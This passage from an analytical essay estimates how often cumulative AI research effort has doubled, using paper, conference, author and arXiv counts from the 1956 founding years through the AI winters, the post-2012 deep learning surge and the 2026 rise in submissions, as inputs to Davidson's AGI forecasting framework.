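### Duplicated work lengthens the delay

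The counts so far don't account for duplicated work. The usual correction replaces r with r^λ. Davidson could safely ignore this correction in steady growth, because each doubling of R then corresponds to λ doublings of effective effort (the integral of r^λ), and dividing by λ restores the original count.

After a break the correction no longer cancels. If the workforce starts to grow at g2, then r^λ grows at λ·g2, and the delay becomes 1/(λ·g2) years. With λ = 0.5 it is twice as long as before. For a field that had been growing steadily at g1, the rescaled count is

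(1/λ)·log2(1 + (g1/g2)·(e^(λ·g2·T) − 1))

In the speed-up, e^(0.5·g2·T) is the square root of 10.7, or 3.28. Effective effort therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 0.703 × 2.28 = 2.60, or 1.38 doublings. Dividing by 0.5 gives a count of 2.76 doublings, compared with 2.97 without the correction.

| | No duplication (λ = 1) | λ = 0.5, rescaled | Count at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up, 16 years | 2.97 | 2.76 | 2.41 |
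| Surge, 14 years | 2.06 | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Freeze, 10 years | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Decline, 10 years | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.38 |

Duplication reduces the effect of a change in the growth rate on every count of doublings. The extra people in a surge contribute less than their numbers suggest, and a field that stops hiring loses less than it otherwise would. In the permanent decline, duplication raises the number of doublings left from 1.5 to 3.0.

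Davidson's reason for ignoring duplication therefore does not extend to his own example of a speed-up. In that example the correction removes only about 0.2 of 3 doublings, which is small compared with his uncertainty about the first-trial probability, but in the surge it removes a quarter of the count. The λ value of 0.5 is only an illustration. A forecaster who is unsure of λ should also be unsure of the count after any sharp change in the growth rate, which was not necessary under steady growth.

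### Short fluctuations disappear from the total

The growth rate of a real workforce also varies from year to year, but these variations have little effect on the growth of cumulative effort. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, calculated this effect for manufactured goods, whose unit costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They assumed that yearly production grows at an average rate g with random shocks. Cumulative production then grows at the same average rate, but the variance of its growth is only about tanh(g/2) times that of yearly production.

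Their formula matches the delay derived above. In one year, h closes a share 1 − e^(−g) of its distance from the workforce growth rate. If we pass independent yearly shocks through a delay of this kind, the share of their variance that remains is

(1 − e^(−g)) / (1 + e^(−g)) = tanh(g/2)

At 11% growth, the variance falls to 5.2% of its original size, so the standard deviation falls to 23%.

Lafond and colleagues tested the formula on 51 products and technologies and found that it worked fairly well overall, although it can be inaccurate for a single product. For styrene, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 8.9 percentage points for production and 0.8 points for cumulative production, compared with the formula's prediction of 2.1 points for the latter. Solar panel production grew much faster, and its standard deviations were 20.2 points for production and 13.3 points for cumulative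 production, compared with a prediction of 8.0.

Part of the smoothness comes from how the totals were built. Each starting stock was estimated by dividing the first year's production by production's average growth rate, much as economists do for research spending, so each total starts at its steady growth rate. For milk, whose production grew by less than 1% a year, the assumed stock was about 125 years' worth of output, which almost guarantees a smooth series.

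Slow swings in growth move h more than fast ones of the same size. When growth makes small swings around an average g, repeating every P years, h swings 1/√(1 + (2π/(gP))²) times as much. If growth averages 11% and swings 5 percentage points either way, h swings 0.8 points either way over a ten-year cycle and 2.8 points over a 40-year cycle. Doublings therefore still track calendar time closely through a short funding cycle, but much less closely through a boom or slump that lasts a generation.

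### Physics abstracts through two world wars

Price chose a cumulative count for this property. He plotted the total number of papers summarised in *Physics Abstracts* since January 1900 and wrote that with a running total "smoothing is automatically effected without loss of accuracy". From 1920 to 1937, the total followed an exponential curve very closely.

He also gives the ratio R/r, writing that at the current rate physicists could have published all the earlier literature in about sixteen years. This makes h equal to 1/16, or 6.25%, and the doubling time 16 × 0.693 = 11.1 years, close to the ten or eleven years he reports. The true ratio must have been higher, because his count leaves out all physics from before 1900.

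Both world wars interrupted this growth. Price drew parallel exponential curves to show their effect, and concluded that physics lost more papers to the wars than it gained from their stimulus to research. Parallel curves have the same growth rate, so moving from one to a lower one means that output was lost but the growth rate did not change permanently.

A rough calculation shows that a wartime slump reduces the cumulative total much less than it reduces output. Suppose that output had been growing at Price's rate and then fell to half its pre-war level for six years. The total would grow by 19% over those years instead of 45%, leaving it 18% below its old path at the end of the war. On a graph that spans several powers of ten, that would look like a slight bend.

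The total at that moment also can't be used to predict what will happen next. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, describes several ways science might have recovered. Growth might have resumed from the wartime low, as it does after the freeze, or after a partial rebound. In the data he examined, it did neither. Price had later plotted how often papers published in 1961 cited work from each earlier year, and citations dipped for the years of both wars. Within some years of each war, they were back on exactly the line they would have followed without it.

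In the example of output that halves for six years, the loss depends heavily on how output recovers. If yearly output returns at once to its old path, cumulative output five years after the war is 13% below where it would have been without the war, and the gap keeps closing. If growth resumes from the wartime low, cumulative output is 31% below after five years and eventually 66% below, a permanent loss of 1.5 doublings.

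Griffith's citation data seem to favour a full recovery and Price's parallel curves suggest a lasting loss, but the two conflict less than they appear to. Price's abstracts run only to about 1950, so the total would not have had time to catch up after the second war even if yearly output had. The citation counts cover only papers that scientists still found useful in 1961, so they might miss a loss of more routine work. Griffith found the full recovery puzzling, given how many scientists and laboratories the wars had destroyed.

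Recovery from the war also masked a slowdown in scientific growth at first. In 1951 Price expected the number of physicists to grow almost fourfold in the next twenty years, barring wars and other disturbances. But Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, reported that scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling further and further short of their old growth since about 1950.

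A running total would have hidden a slowdown for longer. If annual growth had dropped from 7% to 3.5% in 1950, h, the growth rate of the running total, would have had to fall from 6.8% to 3.4% to reflect the full change. In 1960 it would still have been 5.3%, having completed less than half of that fall.

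## Booms and winters in the records of AI research, 1956 to 2011

Histories of AI describe booms separated by AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the term first appeared in a 1984 debate at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). At the meeting, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had worked through the winter of the 1970s, warned businesses that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and that disappointment would follow.

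*Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual dates: a first winter from 1974 to 1981, a boom from 1981 to 1987, and a second winter from 1987 to 1993. But *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning* (Audibert, Lemos and colleagues, 2022) dates the end of the second winter to 2000.

The dates of the booms and winters reflect AI's funding and reputation. To count doublings, we need the number of people doing research. Davidson found no source that directly reports how that number grew, so we use papers, conferences and budgets as substitutes.

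### What papers, conferences and budgets can show

Hajkowicz and colleagues made the broadest count of papers. They sorted 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021, all from the open database The Lens, into 333 research fields. They counted a publication as AI if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one of 214 phrases, such as "computer vision", listed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). About 3.1 million qualified. These include papers by doctors and geographers who used AI methods as well as papers by people who developed them. The count may also miss early papers that used different words from those on the modern list.

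The yearly number of AI publications grew by an average of 17% before 2017. If this is a simple average of yearly percentages, the compound rate was lower, because uneven growth inflates such averages. For example, a 50% rise one year and a 20% fall the next average 15% a year but compound to only 9.5% a year.

AI's share of all publications, a rough guide to the timing, was 0.02% in 1960, stayed below 1% until 1995 and reached 3% in 2017. It grew by about 12% a year up to 1995 and 5% a year afterwards, even though both winters fall in the earlier period.

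In a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jonah Sinick and a co-author found a similar slowdown. In Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, or grew by at least 15% a year. From 1995 to 2010 it grew by about 50% every five years, or 8.4% a year. The Lens also uses Microsoft data, so the two results are not fully independent.

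The OECD's publication counts begin in 1980. Davidson reports that they grew by 9% a year up to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten of those years. If both figures are right, growth averaged about 11% a year over the first 29 years ((1.09^39 / 1.03^10)^(1/29) − 1).

None of these growth figures shows a winter, but paper counts can blur a six-year slump, because researchers who lose a grant may go on publishing finished work for years and students who join during a boom publish only later. Paper counts also rise when each researcher publishes more or a database becomes more complete. They can also understate growth in the number of researchers, because papers have gained authors, as Audibert and colleagues found at AI conferences, and each paper now represents more people.

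Conference attendance responds faster, but it includes companies and curious outsiders who come and go with fashion. Budgets respond fastest, but they reflect what funders wanted to pay for, and we can't tell from a cut how many researchers left.

### A running total from conference papers

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met every two years from 1969 to 2015. Audibert and colleagues counted the papers at nearly every meeting, giving us the longest series here that separates the winters from the boom. If we treat the number of papers as proportional to the workforce, we can calculate cumulative effort, R, and its growth rate, h. One unit of effort is then a year of work by the number of researchers behind one IJCAI paper.

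We need a total for the years before 1969. If the workforce had grown steadily at 13% a year, a long-run estimate discussed below, the total would be r/g = 63/0.122 = 515 units, or about eight years of work by the 1969 workforce. For later years, we draw straight lines between the counts and add up the area underneath. These lines also cover 1979 and 2001, for which Audibert and colleagues had no count.

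| Period | IJCAI papers, first and last meeting | Growth per year | h, start to end | Doublings | Doublings per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the founding years, 1969–1973 | 63, 77 | 5% | 12.2% to 10.0% | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| First winter, 1973–1981 | 77, 106 | 4% | 10.0% to 5.5% | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| Boom, 1981–1987 | 106, 301 | 19% | 5.5% to 9.0% | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Second winter, 1987–1993 | 301, 137 | −12% | 9.0% to 2.9% | 0.49 | 0.8 |
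| Recovery, 1993–2011 | 137, 494 | 7% | 2.9% to 4.9% | 1.10 | 0.6 |

The early rows depend heavily on the starting total. If it were half as large, the first period would contain 0.99 doublings, and if it were twice as large, the period would contain 0.32. The starting total hardly matters by the second winter, when the same changes give between 0.44 and 0.53 doublings.

IJCAI paper counts also understate the field's long-run growth. AAAI started its own conference in 1980, and specialised conferences on machine learning, computer vision and neural networks followed, so IJCAI published a shrinking share of AI research. The number of IJCAI papers grew by only 5% a year between 1969 and 2011.

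The Microsoft counts imply far more doublings. At 15% a year, R doubles twice a decade. When growth fell to 8.4% in 1995, h was still 0.139, so the next 15 years contained

log2(1 + 0.139 × (3.375 − 1)/0.0811) = 2.3 doublings,

or 1.6 per decade. Here 3.375 is the growth of yearly output over those 15 years, and 0.0811 is the continuous rate for 8.4%. Altogether, R doubled about 7.3 times between 1970 and 2010 by this measure, compared with 4.3 times between 1969 and 2011 in the IJCAI series. The IJCAI figures are therefore more useful for comparing one period with the next than for estimating the total.

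### The founding years and the first winter

The evidence for the first decade after the Dartmouth conference is mostly about funding. Audibert and colleagues describe how the US military research agency DARPA began to fund AI projects in the mid-1960s, especially at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. We can't tell from this funding how many people worked in the field.

The number of doublings in these years therefore depends mostly on the assumed stock of earlier research. If the workforce grew at 13% a year and the stock in 1957 was what steady growth at that rate would have produced, R doubled 1.4 times between 1957 and 1965. With the same growth but no AI research before 1956, it doubled 3.9 times.

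Several disappointments preceded the first winter. Computers lacked the memory and speed that AI programs needed, and new results in complexity theory suggested that many problems would remain out of reach. In Britain, many people read a 1973 report by James Lighthill as an attack on the field. Yet the number of papers published at IJCAI more than doubled around the time the winter began, from 77 in 1973 to 141 in 1975 and 200 in 1977.

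The number of IJCAI papers then fell to 106 in 1981. Some of this fall may be because AAAI's conference began the year before, which gave American researchers another place to publish. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting year. IJCAI papers grew by 4% a year from 1973 to 1981 but shrank by 5% a year from 1975 to 1981.

The clearest sign of a slump is the fall in AI's share of computer science publications, from 3.7% in 1970 to 1.9% in 1980, in data from Hajkowicz and colleagues. But computer science was growing very fast. US universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

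Degree counts are only a rough guide to research output, but if computer science publications at least doubled over the decade, the number of AI papers among them rose. Meanwhile, AI's share of publications rose slightly in engineering, mathematics and psychology.

The workforce probably grew through the first winter, at a rate somewhere between the 4% a year of IJCAI papers and the 15% a year of the Microsoft counts. The IJCAI series has more doublings per decade in this winter than in any other period, partly because the 1975 and 1977 counts were high and partly because there was still little earlier work to double.

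### The boom and the second winter

The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought them, and governments started large programmes: the Fifth Generation project in Japan, Alvey in Britain and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in the United States. The number of IJCAI papers grew by 19% a year from 1981 to 1987.

Cumulative effort responded slowly, as it does after any speed-up. It went through 0.78 doublings in six years, whereas steady growth at 19% would have given 1.5. The growth rate of R had fallen to 5.5% by 1981 and had risen to only 9.0% when the boom ended.

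Enthusiasm for AI collapsed when expert systems disappointed their users. A history in Communications of the ACM reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The number of IJCAI papers fell by 54% between 1987 and 1993.

The research workforce probably fell much less. IJCAI papers doubled from 137 in 1993 to 275 in 1995, then dropped to 183 in 1997. These swings are far too erratic to reflect changes in the number of researchers. Researchers also moved between topics. The neural network conference now called NeurIPS began in 1987 with 90 papers and had 158 in 1993. Across both conferences, the number of papers fell 25% between those years, from 391 to 295.

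The same history found no evidence that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers, or that AI courses disappeared. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs. That would have slowed recruitment more than it reduced the existing workforce.

Some work also continued under other names. In the 1990s, companies sold rule-based software as "business logic", and similar methods became central to network security. This work belongs in R only if it brought AGI closer, which is doubtful for much of it. Still, anyone who measures effort by searching for the words "artificial intelligence" would mistake a change of label for researchers leaving the field.

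Teaching moved in the opposite direction from funding. In 1988 a task force on the computer science curriculum listed AI and robotics among nine core areas, and a 1991 model curriculum required all students to take nine lecture hours on them. Sinick and his co-author found that AI made up about 10% of computer science publications in the early 1990s and roughly the same share in each five-year period up to 2010.

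A workforce that stood still or grew slowly fits this evidence better than one that shrank by 12% a year. But even if the workforce shrank in line with the number of IJCAI papers, the six years of the second winter added 1,358 units of effort, almost as many as the 1,387 of the boom, because the workforce was at its peak when the winter began. R doubled fewer times in the winter than in the boom mainly because it started from a total 71% larger.

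### A slow recovery

The records agree more closely after 1993. The number of IJCAI papers grew by 7% a year up to 2011, and the number of AI publications in the Microsoft database grew by 8.4% a year from 1995 to 2010. The OECD figures imply faster growth, 11% a year, but that average covers both the 1980s boom and the recovery.

Funding recovered faster than the number of papers published. Sinick and his co-author report that the US National Science Foundation's budget for Information and Intelligent Systems rose by 530% between 1996 and 2011, or 13% a year. The budget is a poor guide to the number of AI researchers because it also pays for research on databases and on how people use computers, and because the rise includes a 60% jump in 2003.

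In the IJCAI series, R doubled most slowly during the recovery, at 0.6 doublings per decade, even though the workforce was growing again. The growth rate of R had fallen to 2.9% by 1993 and had risen only to 4.9% by 2011. This slow growth is the delayed effect of the earlier decline, though the unusually low count in 1993 exaggerates the effect.

In the Microsoft counts, the pace of doubling also fell after 1995, from 2.0 to 1.6 doublings per decade. Those counts show no interruption during the winters, so the pace fell because publications grew more slowly during the recovery itself. AI may have been maturing, since a field's papers can hardly keep doubling every five years forever.

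### What endpoint averages hide

Another way to estimate growth is to compare the size of the field at two dates. Davidson assumes 10 researchers in 1956 and cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. The average growth rate is (22,400/10)^(1/63) − 1, or 13% a year. He also cites a 2017 study by the Chinese technology company Tencent that put the number of AI researchers at 200,000, which would imply 17% a year. In an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord placed the growth rate between 3% and 12%.

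The starting figure of 10 researchers in 1956 is a rough guess, and raising it to 30 lowers the estimate from 13% to 11%. The definition of a researcher matters more. Under steady growth, R doubles as many times as the workforce does, which is 11.1 times if the field grew from 10 to 22,400 people, using a narrow definition, and 14.3 times if it grew to 200,000, using a broad one.

An average growth rate calculated from two endpoints also does not show how growth varied between them. The Microsoft counts grew by an average of at least 12.7% a year from 1965 to 2010, close to Davidson's 13%, but growth averaged 15% a year before 1995 and 8.4% afterwards.

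If the workforce had stopped growing in both winters and still gone from 10 people in 1956 to 22,400 in 2019, it would have had to grow by 16.7% a year in the other 50 years. The next table compares this path with steady growth of 13% a year to show how much the path could matter. Both paths start from a total of 82 researcher-years.

| Period | Doublings, steady growth | Doublings, no growth in winters |
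|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| First winter, 1974–1981 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Boom, 1981–1987 | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| Second winter, 1987–1993 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| 1993–2019 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Total | 11.1 | 10.8 |

The two paths differ by only 0.3 doublings in total, because faster growth in the other years makes up for most of the loss. They differ more in when the doublings occur. With no hiring, the 13 winter years contain 1.8 doublings instead of 2.3, a reduction of nearly a quarter. The boom also contains about a quarter fewer doublings than the same years on the steady path, even though its workforce grows faster.

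The IJCAI paper counts give a similar result for the long run. If the number of papers had grown smoothly from 63 in 1969 to 494 in 2011, R would have doubled 4.2 times, compared with 4.3 on the actual path. The agreement is partly luck, because the 2011 meeting was unusually large. If we stop in 2009, at 331 papers, the smooth path gives 3.8 doublings and the actual path 4.2.

The first winter had no lasting effect on cumulative research effort. Steady growth from 63 papers in 1969 to 301 in 1987 would have added 2,740 units of effort, while the actual slump and boom added 2,810.

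The second winter slowed the doublings. If papers had kept growing after 1987 at their average rate since 1969, 9.1% a year, R would have doubled 0.78 times by 1993 instead of 0.49. This 36% reduction is probably an overestimate, because it is based on the assumption that the fall in IJCAI papers reflects a fall in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers instead stayed constant, which is more plausible, R would have doubled 0.63 times, about a fifth less than 0.78.

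The winters matter less to a forecast based on doublings of cumulative effort than their reputation suggests. Conference attendance fell after 1986 and took about 25 years to recover, but cumulative effort kept growing throughout. The field's growth rate over the whole period is more uncertain. The IJCAI and Microsoft series differ by about three doublings over four decades, several times the number lost to either winter.

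## The surge in AI research since 2012

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies and universities then moved quickly into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and AI research boomed again. We have far better records of this boom than of earlier ones, but the growth rates they give vary even more, from 3% to 50% a year depending on what we count.

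### The estimates available in 2020

Davidson found figures for the growth of the AI workforce ranging from 3% to 21% a year. The highest came from conference attendance between 2011 and 2018, and the lowest from OECD counts for the 2010s. His central forecast is based on growth of 11.4% a year, which covers two decades of papers and came from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

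Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. In the early 2010s, attendance had only just recovered from its long slump, so its growth started from a low base. The 11.4% figure averages the boom with the slower years before it. Even successive editions of the AI Index differ. Hajkowicz and colleagues quote the 2020 edition's figure of an almost 12-fold rise in the number of AI papers over the 20 years to 2019, or about 13% a year.

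Measured growth also depends on the type of publication. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, a 2026 analysis of 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, found that journal papers increased 18-fold and conference papers 8-fold, equivalent to 9.8% and 6.9% a year over 31 years.

The OECD's 3% is probably too low, since newer counts for the same decade are all higher, but it is harder to explain. Differences in which journals and conferences a database covers, and how promptly it adds them, seem a more likely cause than the wording of the search. The wording is an unlikely cause because Hajkowicz and colleagues used the OECD's own phrases and found that AI publications grew by an average of 26% a year in the five years to 2021.

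### Publications and conferences up to 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports about 102,000 AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The number grew by (258/102)^(1/11) − 1, or 8.8% a year, barely faster than the 8.4% a year in the Microsoft database between 1995 and 2010. It rose by only 6.3% in 2024, though this figure may be too low because databases often add recent papers late.

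Growth looks faster in figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which counts English-language AI articles by country. Between 2019 and 2024, yearly output rose 119% in China and 212% in India, compared with 35% in the United States and 11% in France. Assuming each country's output grew smoothly, the ten countries with the most articles together published about 83% more in 2024 than in 2019, or 13% a year. China accounts for nearly half of that increase and India for more than a quarter. Articles with authors in two countries count twice in this total, and some of the growth may come from researchers who switched to publishing in English.

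Hajkowicz and colleagues found a higher rate, 26% a year, because they included every discipline, and so counted work that few people would consider an attempt to build AGI. For example, dentistry had the fastest rise in AI's share of publications between 2020 and 2021.

The leading conferences grew faster than computer science publications as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five of them: AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), where most papers concern deep learning. They published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of 26% a year. But IJCAI did not meet in 2014. If we add the 494 papers from its 2011 meeting to the 2014 total, growth falls to 22% a year.

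Attendance at the 16 conferences in the AI Index reached 101,120 in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, 11,040 at ICLR and 6,290 at AAAI. IJCAI, which provides the longest series covering the AI winters, drew only 2,370. Stanford HAI warns that these totals include online participants, whom organisers find hard to count. The combined total also counts each person once for every conference they attend.

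### Counting authors instead of papers

A count of people would come closer to measuring the workforce. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) identified the distinct people who wrote computer science papers up to 2025. They drew on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, on submissions to the ICLR conference, and on DBLP, a bibliography of formally published work.

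The number of people who posted at least one computer science paper on arXiv grew 19% a year, from 155,620 in 2021 to 308,583 in 2025. In the AI categories, the authors' figures imply growth of 34% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Much of this growth comes from existing researchers starting to use arXiv. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers increased 12.3-fold on arXiv but only 2.0-fold in DBLP. About three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

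In DBLP, which covers all of computer science, the number of authors grew by 6.9% a year between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023. We can roughly estimate the growth for AI by combining this with data from arXiv, where the continuous growth rate was 0.091 higher for AI authors than for all computer science authors. If the same difference held in formal publications, the rate for AI authors would be 0.067 + 0.091 = 0.158, or 17% a year. This is probably too high, because AI researchers may have adopted arXiv more readily than other computer scientists.

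An author is also not the same as a full-time researcher. Of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. Many authors contribute little to any one paper. If co-authors share the credit for each paper equally, nine in ten authors whose credit for 2025 totaled less than a quarter of a paper had only one paper that year, with at least five authors.

Total headcounts are less useful for measuring growth because their definitions vary widely. The AI Index lists about 523,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in 2025 across 21 countries, not including China. Davidson's narrower count for 2019 was 22,400. If both figures measured the same thing, the workforce would have grown 69% a year, which no other broad measure supports.

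Authors can be hard to count even within one dataset. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports 194 authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, growth of 34% a year. The dataset has only 91 papers for 2000, fewer than the 158 that NeurIPS alone published in 1993, so much of the apparent growth must come from incomplete coverage of the early years.

### Doublings of cumulative effort since 2012

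To turn growth into doublings, we need to know how much work the field had done by 2012. In the Microsoft counts, the growth rate of cumulative effort, h, was 0.139 in 1995, so R was 1/0.139 = 7.2 years of work by that year's workforce. Under growth of 8.4% a year, R approaches 1/0.0811 = 12.3 years. By 2012, 17 years later, a quarter of the gap between 7.2 and 12.3 remained, since e^(−0.0811 × 17) = 0.25. R was therefore 12.3 − 0.25 × 5.1 = 11.0 years, and h was 1/11.0 = 0.091.

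We can now apply the formula for a change in growth to the AI Index series, treating publications as proportional to people. At 8.8% a year, the continuous rate g is 0.0843, and yearly output grows 2.75-fold between the end of 2012 and the end of 2024. R grows by a factor of

1 + 0.091 × (2.75 − 1)/0.0843 = 2.89,

which is 1.5 doublings. If output has kept growing at 6.3% a year since then, 2025 and 2026 add another 0.24 doublings, for a total of 1.8 by the end of 2026.

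If there had been no surge and the field had always grown at Davidson's 11%, cumulative effort would have doubled 2.1 times over the same 14 years. By this broad measure, it has doubled slightly less often than that since 2012.

Over the 14 years, h fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.3%, but it is still above the latest growth rate of publications, which is 6.3% a year, or 6.1% when expressed continuously. If publications keep growing at that rate, doublings of R will become less frequent.

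The result changes if the number of people grew faster than the number of papers. In DBLP, output per author, with credit for each paper split among its co-authors, fell by 18.5% between 2010 and 2023 because teams grew faster than the number of papers each person worked on. Adjusting the AI Index series for this decline raises the total from 1.8 to 1.9 doublings. Using the rough estimate that the number of AI authors grew by 17% a year gives 2.5 doublings by the end of 2026, when h reaches 14.5%, about one point below g.

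The starting total matters about as much as the growth rate. In the IJCAI series, h was only 4.9% in 2011, so R equalled 20 years of work instead of 11. Starting the AI Index series from that ratio gives 1.2 doublings since 2012 instead of 1.8. The Microsoft counts are probably the better guide to the total.

The surge is clearer if we include AI publications from every discipline. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that more than half of the AI publications they counted appeared in the last five years of their data, 2017 to 2021, so the cumulative total more than doubled over that period. We don't need to assume a starting stock, because their count begins in 1960, when there were few AI publications.

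We can also work backwards from this doubling to find h. If yearly output grew at 26%, or g = 0.231, it increased 3.18-fold in five years. For R to double exactly, h at the end of 2016 must have been 0.231/(3.18 − 1) = 10.6%. By the end of 2021 it would have risen to 10.6% × 3.18/2 = 16.9%, still six percentage points below g. If growth then slowed to the 13% a year in ETO's figures, h would already be above the new g of 12.1%, as it is after the stylised surge ends.

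### Narrower definitions of the field

A forecaster who expects AGI to come from deep learning might leave out research on expert systems and other older methods. This changes the count because the narrower field has grown faster and has less past work to double.

The five conferences are a moderately narrow definition of the field. If the ratio of their yearly output to their cumulative total was the same as in the whole field, they had published 1,700/0.091, or about 18,700 papers, before 2014. They published 56,800 more from 2014 to 2024, bringing the total to 75,500, which is 2.0 doublings in 11 years. In 2024 the ratio r/R was 12,026/75,500 = 15.9%, nearly four points below the workforce growth rate of 19.6%. The total would have doubled 2.8 times if the assumed starting total were half as large, and 1.3 times if it were twice as large.

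ICLR alone gives a much narrower definition. Li and colleagues found that the number of people submitting papers to it rose 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 50% a year (g = 0.402). Suppose that these authors represent the deep learning workforce, and that the field started from nothing in 2012 and always grew at this rate. By 2017 it had done as much work as its 2017 workforce would do in 2.2 years, so h was 0.464. The next eight years contain

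log2(1 + 0.464 × (25 − 1)/0.402) = 4.8 doublings.

If deep learning had instead started with 11 years' worth of earlier work, as AI overall did in 2012, the same growth would give only 2.7 doublings. Deep learning's short history therefore accounts for about two of the 4.8 doublings.

| What the series counts | Period | Growth per year | h, start to end | Doublings per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
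| AI publications in computer science | 2012–2024 | 8.8% | 9.1% to 8.7% | 1.3 |
| AI publications in all disciplines | 2016–2021 | 26% | 10.6% to 16.9% | 2.0 |
| Papers at five AI conferences | 2013–2024 | 22% | 9.1% to 15.9% | 1.8 |
| Authors submitting to ICLR, no work before 2012 | 2017–2025 | 50% | 46% to 40% | 6.1 |

The last row overstates the growth of deep learning, since many ICLR authors had already worked on neural networks but submitted their papers elsewhere. Neural network research also predates 2012, as NeurIPS had been publishing it since 1987. For both reasons, the true number of doublings is lower.

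It is hard to say where a narrow definition should stop. Restricting the field to language models, or to one kind of language model, could leave even less past work and give even more doublings. A narrow definition also risks relying on hindsight, because nobody knew in 1990 which methods would succeed. A forecaster who leaves out the unsuccessful ones ignores work that was just as much an attempt to build AGI. The broad definition is more consistent for a forecast that starts in 1956 and counts all AI research.

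The field could be defined even more narrowly as the leading laboratories, but no consistent yearly count of their research staff seems to be public. Paper counts are a poor substitute for staff counts. According to the AI Index, companies built more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 but wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

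A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the effect of a short history. If its staff has doubled every year since it was founded, its cumulative effort soon approaches 1/ln 2 = 1.44 years of work by its current staff and doubles about once a year. If hiring then stops, the next doubling takes 1.44 years and the one after that 2.9. A forecast based on such a laboratory would be very sensitive to whether rapid hiring continued.

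### When papers stopped tracking people

Until 2025, the number of papers was a reasonable guide to the number of authors. Li and colleagues attribute 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2022 and 2025 to growth in the number of authors if co-authors share the credit for a paper, and 91.1% if only the first author gets credit.

People who posted papers in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, again with shared credit, but new authors published so much less that average output per author hardly moved. If the flow of new authors slows while established ones continue to publish more, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of authors.

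Submissions to arXiv have since risen much faster. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the monthly submission totals across all subjects.

| Month | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply, partly because AI tools make parts of research faster and easier. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which she calls a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026), who criticised the limit in a blog post, says it also counts rejected papers and allows only three active submissions at a time.

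Submissions to arXiv kept rising despite the limit on papers per submitter, reaching 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). With a limit of two papers each, that requires at least 21,000 submitters, so a handful of very prolific people cannot explain the increase. However, the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so members of a team can take turns.

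Human effort did not double along with submissions. If the number of researchers had kept growing at 9.6% a year, it would have risen by 20% between September 2024 and September 2026, and submissions per researcher would have risen by 63%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has yet published a count of distinct authors for 2026. But training researchers takes years, so many of the extra papers probably come from people already in the field.

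The distortion is larger in AI. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Some of that growth may come from authors who now label their work as AI, because the category is one of several that cover the field.

Such errors have had a limited effect on cumulative effort so far, because R responds slowly. Someone who mistook a sixfold rise in papers for a sixfold rise in people would count 0.57 doublings in two years, compared with 0.24 if the workforce grew at 6.3% a year. But if papers per person stayed at the higher level, most of the error would come later. The assumed workforce would remain 6/1.13 = 5.3 times too large, and the count would eventually be too high by log2(5.3) = 2.4 doublings, which is more than the AI Index series shows for the whole field since 2012.

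For estimates that extend past 2025, counting distinct authors, weighted by how much each contributes, is therefore safer than counting papers. Including the research that AI systems now do would raise the total further.

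## Evidence from fields whose growth rate changed

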